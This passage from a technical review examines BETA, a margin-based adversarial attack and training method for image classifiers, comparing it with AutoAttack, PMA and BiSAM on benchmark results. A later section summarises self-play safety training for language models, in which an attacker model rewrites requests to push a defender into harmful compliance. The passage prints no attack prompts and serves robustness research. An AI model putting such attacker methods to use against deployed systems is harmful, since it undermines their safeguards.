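*Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes a better procedure, AttackBench, which gives every attack a fixed budget of forward and backward passes and measures how close each comes to the best result from all of them combined. This kind of comparison would show whether BETA's objective reduces the computation needed or whether BETA is faster only because it stops sooner.

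Cutting AutoAttack's budget can make it less accurate. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used 40 steps instead of 100, left out FAB, and made other cuts. It reported accuracies about 0.5 points above those on RobustBench. BETA's average gap of 0.10 points is smaller, but the two studies tested different networks.

### Newer attacks with one search

Xie and colleagues came closer to AutoAttack's accuracy with far less work. They replaced the margin between logits with a margin between probabilities:

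$$L = p_{\max} - p_y,$$

where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class and $p_{\max}$ is the highest probability of any wrong class. Like the margin between logits, $L$ is positive exactly when the prediction is wrong. Its exact maximiser is therefore an adversarial example whenever one exists, by the same argument as for BETA.

The two margins differ in how they guide the search. The gradient of the probability margin is

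$$\nabla L = p_y\,\nabla(-\ln p_y) + p_{\max}\,\nabla(\ln p_{\max}).$$

The first term follows ordinary cross-entropy, which lowers the correct class's probability in favour of all the others. The second raises the probability of the leading wrong class. For the unperturbed cat photograph, the weights are 0.78 and 0.11, so the search starts almost like a cross-entropy attack. Near the point where the prediction changes, the weights are equal and the search follows the margin between logits. The attack can therefore explore several wrong classes before concentrating on one.

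Xie and colleagues' Probability Margin Attack (PMA) takes 100 steps in a single run. The first 25 steps work on only one of the two probabilities, and the rest use the full margin. On the 29 robust networks they tested, PMA's accuracy estimates were at most 0.37 points above AutoAttack's, and slightly below them on two networks. On one ImageNet network, PMA took 718 seconds and AutoAttack took 22,328, about 31 times as long. They also combined PMA with a version of APGD-T, which gave a lower accuracy than AutoAttack on all 29 networks, by 0.02 to 0.15 points, in about a quarter of the time.

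They didn't compare PMA with BETA, and no one else appears to have published a comparison of BETA with these newer attacks. But six of their CIFAR-10 networks also appear in the BETA study, so the two studies' results can be compared on those networks. The single margin search uses APGD with the margin between logits. MIFPE is a form of cross-entropy that *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes as a remedy for rounding errors. In the last column, an image counts as broken if any of 17 attacks succeeded.

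| Network, with AutoAttack score | Single margin search, 100 steps | MIFPE, 100 steps | PMA, 100 steps | BETA, 270 steps | 17 attacks combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16, 70.69 | 71.54 | 70.82 | 70.67 | 70.78 | 70.56 |
| WideResNet-28-10, 67.31 | 68.18 | 67.51 | 67.33 | 67.37 | 67.20 |
| WideResNet-70-16, 66.58 | 67.70 | 66.86 | 66.80 | 66.75 | 66.52 |
| WideResNet-70-16, 66.11 | 67.68 | 66.41 | 66.24 | 66.27 | 66.04 |
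| WideResNet-A4, 65.79 | 66.82 | 66.02 | 65.87 | 65.88 | 65.68 |
| WideResNet-106-16, 64.64 | 65.52 | 64.85 | 64.69 | 64.73 | 64.52 |

PMA has the lower score on five of the six networks and BETA on one. The two studies' AutoAttack scores for the same networks differ by up to 0.04 points, so most of the gaps between PMA and BETA are too small to matter. The attacks differ more clearly in computation, since PMA used 100 gradient steps and BETA used 270. The combined attacks also show that BETA missed known adversarial examples for about 0.2% of the images.

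### Which part of BETA does the work?

BETA combines a margin objective, a separate search for each wrong class and an ordinary optimiser. Robey and colleagues didn't test these parts separately on the nine networks, but other results suggest how much each contributes.

Using the margin isn't enough by itself to match BETA. On the six shared networks, a single margin search left accuracy 0.8 to 1.4 points higher than BETA did. BETA took 2.7 times as many steps, but its separate searches probably account for much of the difference. Croce and Hein compared two versions of their own attack, one that searched nine target classes and one that had no target but used five random starts. The targeted version was stronger on 35 of 36 networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

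MIFPE, which runs one search with a modified cross-entropy, came within 0.14 points of BETA on all six networks. So an accurate estimate here requires neither a separate search for every class nor a margin in place of cross-entropy, though unmodified cross-entropy is clearly weaker.

RMSprop may make BETA a slightly weaker attack. Xie and colleagues compared Adam, a close relative of RMSprop, with steps that use only the sign of the gradient. In a single search using the margin between logits, Adam was the weaker attack on six networks, leaving accuracy 0.6 to 1.2 points higher than sign steps did. They tried only one set of parameters for Adam, and BETA's nine searches may make up for a weaker optimiser. Still, sign steps are an obvious improvement to try, and APGD-T already uses them.

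Robey and colleagues show that, at least on these networks, an estimate can be accurate without AutoAttack's elaborate step-size rules or its four attacks. An off-the-shelf optimiser applied to a margin for each class comes within 0.17 points of AutoAttack's estimate.

### Networks that hide their gradients

All nine networks are good targets for a gradient attack. RobustBench doesn't normally accept networks whose gradients are mostly zero, networks that make random choices, or networks that solve an optimisation problem for each prediction. Croce and colleagues explain that such defences often make standard attacks fail without making the network much more robust. BETA's leaderboard results therefore don't show how well it would work on such defences.

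A margin objective solves the problem of cross-entropy gradients vanishing when a network is very confident, but it doesn't help if the network itself blocks or distorts the gradient. Croce and Hein tested a defence called k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the strongest signals in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Its published robust accuracy was 52.4%. APGD-T reduced this to 32.34%, while FAB-T broke no images. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, reduced it to 20.44%, and all four attacks together reduced it to 18.50%. With more random starts for Square Attack and one for APGD-CE, the figure fell to 7.40%.

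BETA follows the network's own gradients, as APGD-T does, so it would probably overestimate the robustness of this defence too. AutoAttack needs Square Attack for such cases, which is a good reason to keep it even though it adds almost nothing on ordinary networks.

Even AutoAttack can overestimate robustness. MeanSparse, a 2024 method, adds an operation to a trained network. Adding it to the network that now leads the leaderboard raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%. An attack that replaced the operation's gradient with a more useful approximation reduced it to 73.10%, erasing the apparent gain. On CIFAR-100, the same kind of attack reduced a MeanSparse network's robust accuracy from 44.78% to 42.25%, according to RobustBench. The robust accuracy of another defence, based on differential equations, fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when the attack also tried perturbations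 made for the defence's underlying network.

These attacks work because someone adapted them to the defence. BETA's objective could be part of an adapted attack, but no one seems to have tried it.

### Other norms, datasets and numbers of classes

The evaluation covers only CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, and results for similar attacks suggest that its findings may not carry over to other settings. Under $\ell_2$ budgets, Croce and Hein found only marginal differences between cross-entropy, the margin and their rescaled margin, so a better objective would improve the attack less. On MNIST, with a larger budget of 0.3, their untargeted attack was stronger than the targeted one on six of nine networks, and Square Attack was at least as strong as every gradient attack on all nine.

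The number of classes is a bigger problem for BETA because it searches every incorrect class, while AutoAttack always uses nine targets. At 30 steps per class, BETA needs 2,970 gradient steps per image on CIFAR-100 and 29,970 on ImageNet. The ImageNet figure is about 300 times PMA's 100 steps. If running time grew in proportion, BETA would take about two and a half days for the evaluation that took PMA 12 minutes and AutoAttack 6.2 hours.

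BETA could search only the wrong classes that score highest on the clean image, as AutoAttack does. Tariolle and Yger provide some evidence that these classes are good targets. On an ordinarily trained ImageNet network, a version of Square Attack that used cross-entropy succeeded on 96% of images when it targeted the highest-scoring wrong class from the start, compared with 81% without a target and 53% with a random one.

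## How has the proposal been received and used?

The paper by Robey and colleagues won a workshop prize in 2023 and appeared in 2024 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The method that most clearly builds on it is BiSAM, which shares two authors with the paper and makes ordinary classifiers slightly more accurate. The leading adversarial training recipes don't appear to use the paper's attacker.

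### From preprint to thesis

The preprint came out in June 2023. That year the authors gave a talk on it at AdvML-Frontiers, an adversarial machine learning workshop at the ICML conference, where it won the best paper award, according to EPFL's *Best paper award for LIONS @ AdvML-Frontiers'23* (2023). EPFL is the Swiss university where Latorre and Cevher worked, and LIONS is Cevher's laboratory.

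The NeurIPS reviewers were less enthusiastic. The authors' *A message to the AC* lists the four scores as 4, 4, 5 and 7, where 4 means "borderline reject". Besides the objections about computation, evidence and overstatement, one reviewer asked whether the method would work outside classification. The authors replied that this was too much to expect of a conference paper. The reviewer who gave a 7 credited them with a new understanding of robust overfitting but saw little improvement in performance. The authors agreed and said they had never claimed otherwise. The paper did not appear at NeurIPS, and ICLR accepted it as a poster.

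The revised preprint includes the example with two outputs and the comparison of running times that the authors had offered reviewers in this exchange. It also discusses the reflected-loss paper by Mianjy and Arora, which came out after the first version. The main claims hardly changed. Apart from punctuation, the ICLR abstract differs from the workshop abstract only in dropping the word "naturally", and it still says that the surrogate voids all guarantees.

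Robey and his coauthors had also promised a paragraph admitting that BETA-AT computes a perturbation for every class and discards all but one. The paragraph is missing from the ICLR paper but appears in Robey's thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, whose third chapter is the paper. The thesis is dated 2024, and Robey posted it online in September 2025.

In *Enhancing AI robustness for more secure and reliable systems*, an article for general readers, Mitchell (2023) made larger claims than those in the paper. Mitchell wrote that the work had won its award for correcting an error in a well-established training method, and quoted Cevher calling that method the "textbook way". Mitchell also wrote that the new approach effectively replaces the old one and applies to video filtering, self-driving cars and surveillance. The training experiments behind it used one small network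 on CIFAR-10. Mitchell credited the method with an attack that adapts continuously, although standard adversarial training also computes a new attack at every step. The cross-entropy attacker is flawed when there are more than two classes, but the reviewers questioned how much follows from this flaw.

### The same argument applied to weights

Xie, Latorre and colleagues (2024), in *Improving SAM Requires Rethinking its Optimization Formulation*, applied the reasoning to sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). SAM is a way to train ordinary classifiers, and the thing it perturbs is the network's weights, not the image. The idea is that a network whose loss stays low when its weights shift slightly will do better on new data. With $L$ for the average loss and $\delta$ for the change in the weights, the problem is

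$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \rho} L(\theta + \delta).$$

At each step, SAM computes the gradient of the loss and moves the weights a distance $\rho$ uphill. It then computes a second gradient at that point and uses it to update the original weights. Both the uphill move and the update normally use cross-entropy.

Xie, Latorre and colleagues object that the uphill move may raise cross-entropy without causing any errors, and they support this with the same example of two outputs. Their method, BiSAM, keeps cross-entropy for the update but chooses the uphill move using a lower bound on the classification error. The bound uses a function $\phi$ of the margin that is at most 0 when the margin is negative or zero, and at most 1 when it is positive. The error on one image is then at least the largest $\phi(M_j)$ over all classes, where the correct class has a margin of zero.

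Handling each class separately would require a different weight change for every class. To avoid that cost, BiSAM replaces the maximum with a smooth version and averages it over the images in a batch:

$$Q = \frac{1}{\mu}\ln \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{\mu\,\phi(M_j)}.$$

This can exceed the maximum by up to $\ln(K)/\mu$, so subtracting that amount gives a valid lower bound. The BETA paper's appendix on SBETA-AT lacks this correction.

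Xie, Latorre and colleagues tested two choices of $\phi$:

- **tanh:** $\phi(M) = \tanh(\alpha M)$, with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\mu = 10$ on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.
- **−log:** $\phi(M) = 1 - \ln\big(1 + (e-1)e^{-M}\big)$, with $\mu = 1$ on the same datasets.

The tanh and −log curves both equal 0 at a margin of zero and approach 1 as the wrong class pulls ahead. When the correct class is far ahead, the gradient of the tanh curve fades, while the −log curve keeps a slope close to 1. For this reason they recommend −log, which is Mianjy and Arora's reflected loss shifted right by 0.54 and up by 1.

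### The smoothing brings the problem back

The smooth version of the bound undoes much of the argument for it. With −log and $\mu = 1$, the objective for one image simplifies to

$$Q = \ln\Big(1 + \sum_{j\neq y} h(M_j)\Big), \qquad h(M) = \frac{e}{1 + (e-1)e^{-M}}.$$

Cross-entropy has the same form, with $e^{M_j}$ in place of $h(M_j)$. BiSAM's objective therefore still sums contributions from all the wrong classes, so many wrong classes that score just below the correct one can outweigh one that scores above it.

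In the two-output example with ten classes, $Q$ is 2.24 for output A, which is right, and 0.71 for output B, which is wrong, so BiSAM's maximiser chooses A, the same mistake that a maximiser using cross-entropy makes. The tanh version, with the settings above, also ranks A higher. Xie, Latorre and colleagues correctly point out that the maximum before smoothing would choose B, but their algorithm doesn't use that maximum.

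The lower bound is also too loose to be much use at these settings. If one wrong class is far ahead and all the others are far behind, $Q$ is about $\ln(1+e) = 1.31$. Subtracting $\ln 10$ gives a lower bound of −0.99, which adds nothing because an error can't be below 0. The fading gradient also returns when the correct class is far ahead, because $h(M)$ is then close to $1.58\,e^M$.

BiSAM differs from SAM on images the network already misclassifies. In a two-class problem where the wrong class leads by 3, the slope of cross-entropy with respect to the margin is 0.95, while that of $Q$ is 0.06. When SAM changes the weights to increase its loss, it can therefore gain a lot by making wrong predictions worse. BiSAM gains little that way, so images that are still classified correctly have more influence on the direction of its weight changes. This may explain why, on one CIFAR-10 network, BiSAM's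 weight changes turned more correct predictions into errors than SAM's did.

Even without smoothing, the guarantee in Proposition 1 would not hold for BiSAM, because the same weight change applies to every image in the batch. For example, one change might make the network wrong on two images by a margin of 0.1 each, while another makes it wrong on the first by 3 and leaves it right on the second. The average −log bound is 0.06 for the first change and 0.46 for the second, so maximising the bound selects the second change, which causes half as many errors.

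### What BiSAM gained

The experiments measured accuracy on ordinary test data, with no attacker. The table gives the main results in per cent. The CIFAR rows without label noise are averages over five networks, each trained six times, and the ImageNet row is an average over three runs.

| Task | Ordinary training | SAM | BiSAM (−log) | BiSAM (tanh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.48 | 95.78 | 95.88 | 95.93 |
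| CIFAR-100 | 77.93 | 78.52 | 78.78 | 78.79 |
| ImageNet | not run | 75.83 | 75.96 | 76.02 |
| Flowers (fine-tuning) | not run | 98.79 | 98.93 | 98.87 |
| Pets (fine-tuning) | not run | 93.66 | 94.15 | 93.81 |
| CIFAR-10, 80% of labels corrupted | 44.44 | 44.68 | 50.00 | 48.57 |

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the recommended version beats SAM by 0.10 and 0.26 points. Xie, Latorre and colleagues describe these gains as 33.3% and 44.1%, measured relative to SAM's own gain over ordinary training. The gains are small, but variation between runs would not easily explain them. The ImageNet gain of 0.13 points is about the size of its standard error. Adding the −log version to two existing variants of SAM raised average CIFAR-10 accuracy by 0.07 and 0.15 points.

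BiSAM's largest gain over SAM on clean CIFAR-10 labels was 0.78 points, for the tanh version on ResNet-56, the network that the researchers had used to tune $\alpha$ and $\mu$. BiSAM gained 5.3 points in a test with corrupted labels, but SAM's accuracy in that test had a standard deviation of 4 points. With 40% of the labels corrupted, BiSAM was slightly less accurate than SAM.

BiSAM needs two gradients per step, like SAM, so it avoids the main practical drawback of BETA-AT. Its results suggest that it can be useful to give the maximising player a different objective from the minimising player. They are weak evidence for the original diagnosis, because BiSAM's objective can still score a right answer higher than a wrong one.

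### Bilevel solvers

Researchers who design general methods for bilevel problems have also taken up adversarial training. Abolfazli and colleagues used it as an example in 2025. *A Doubly Stochastically Perturbed Algorithm for Linearly Constrained Bilevel Optimization* (2025) gave the network and the attacker separate objectives, as Robey and colleagues advocate. In its experiments, bilevel methods generally did better than standard adversarial training and TRADES. The experiments did not include BETA-AT, so they don't show that a margin attacker helps.

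*Lower-Level Agnostic Bilevel Optimization* (2026) keeps the cross-entropy attacker and runs it with PGD. Its method, LeGo-BiO, estimates how the perturbation changes with the weights, which BETA-AT's update leaves out. It treats the attack as a black box, runs it at different weights and compares the resulting perturbations. This avoids the second derivatives that make the usual formula impractical.

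When the attack is exact, that movement doesn't matter if both players use cross-entropy, but it can still matter for BETA-AT. LeGo-BiO would therefore suit BETA's attacker better than the attacker in LeGo-BiO's own experiment.

### Attackers and defenders that write text

Researchers have also treated the safety training of language models as a game in which an attacker model writes prompts and a defender model learns to answer them safely. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) makes this game zero-sum. Each answer receives a reward between −1 and 1, which the defender is trained to raise and the attacker to lower.

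The zero-sum form guarantees that, at a Nash equilibrium, no prompt can push the defender's expected reward below 0. The defender can always refuse, and the theorem assumes that a refusal earns exactly 0. If a prompt pushed the expected reward lower, the attacker would switch to it, and the defender would then do better by refusing. *MAGIC* (2026) points out that this guarantee holds only on average. A defender that earns 0.5 nine times out of ten and −1 the tenth time still averages 0.35. *MAGIC* instead has the attacker move first and the defender respond, and it offers a guarantee for every individual answer.

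Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, argue for a non-zero-sum game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker rewrites harmful and harmless requests without changing their meaning. The defender should help with the harmless requests and deflect the harmful ones towards safe information. In a zero-sum game, the attacker wins if it makes the defender produce gibberish, because gibberish is neither helpful nor a good deflection. Paulus and colleagues think this makes the attacker's task too easy and leaves the defender fragile.

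Paulus and colleagues' solution is to swap the goals, so that the attacker is rewarded when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one. Gibberish is then bad for both players, so their interests are no longer exactly opposed. In tests on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, the team reports better resistance to attacks with little or no loss of usefulness.

Paulus and colleagues reach a non-zero-sum game by a different route from Robey and colleagues. They deliberately train an attacker whose goal isn't the opposite of the defender's, which is closer to the older work on spam, whereas Robey and colleagues' attacker still aims for exactly what the defender tries to avoid. Both groups worry about attackers that score well without producing the failures most useful for training. The drawback of Paulus and colleagues' change is that the zero-sum guarantee relies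 on the attacker exploiting every weakness, and an attacker that isn't rewarded for gibberish wouldn't exploit a weakness to it.

### Why training recipes haven't changed

In 2023, the authors told reviewers that all ten of the top methods on RobustBench used TRADES, citing the website of one of its creators. The TRADES attacker searches for a large change in the network's output rather than the largest margin. No later leaderboard entry appears to have switched to BETA's attacker, and the 2026 paper on LeGo-BiO still uses PGD with cross-entropy.

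None of these sources records anyone trying BETA-AT and rejecting it, so the reasons for not using it can only be inferred. The most obvious is the amount of computation it requires. With ten classes, BETA-AT needs about eight times as much computation as PGD-10 training, and leading recipes already train very large networks on tens or hundreds of millions of synthetic images.

The benefit is also small for anyone who can stop training early. With ten steps per search, BETA-AT's best weights scored up to 1.1 points lower than those from standard training under PGD-10, PGD-40 and APGD, and 0.9 points higher under BETA. Leaderboard competitors can keep their best weights, so they have little need for a method whose main advantage is in the final weights.

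No one has shown that BETA improves a strong training recipe. According to *A message to the AC*, a reviewer suggested combining it with other remedies for robust overfitting, including extra data. The authors found the idea interesting but declined because they wanted to compare formulations without the additional techniques needed for leaderboard results.

Robey's thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, includes results for DALE, a 2021 method that Robey co-developed. DALE needs less computation than BETA-AT because it finds perturbations with noisy gradient steps and doesn't search every class. In the thesis, it reaches 50.02% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a PGD attack with the usual perturbation budget. The best weights from BETA-AT reached 45.67% under PGD-10 with ten steps per search and 49.96% with twenty. The experiments weren't matched, so the ranking is uncertain,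 but a practitioner comparing these figures would have little reason to run BETA-AT's nine searches per image.
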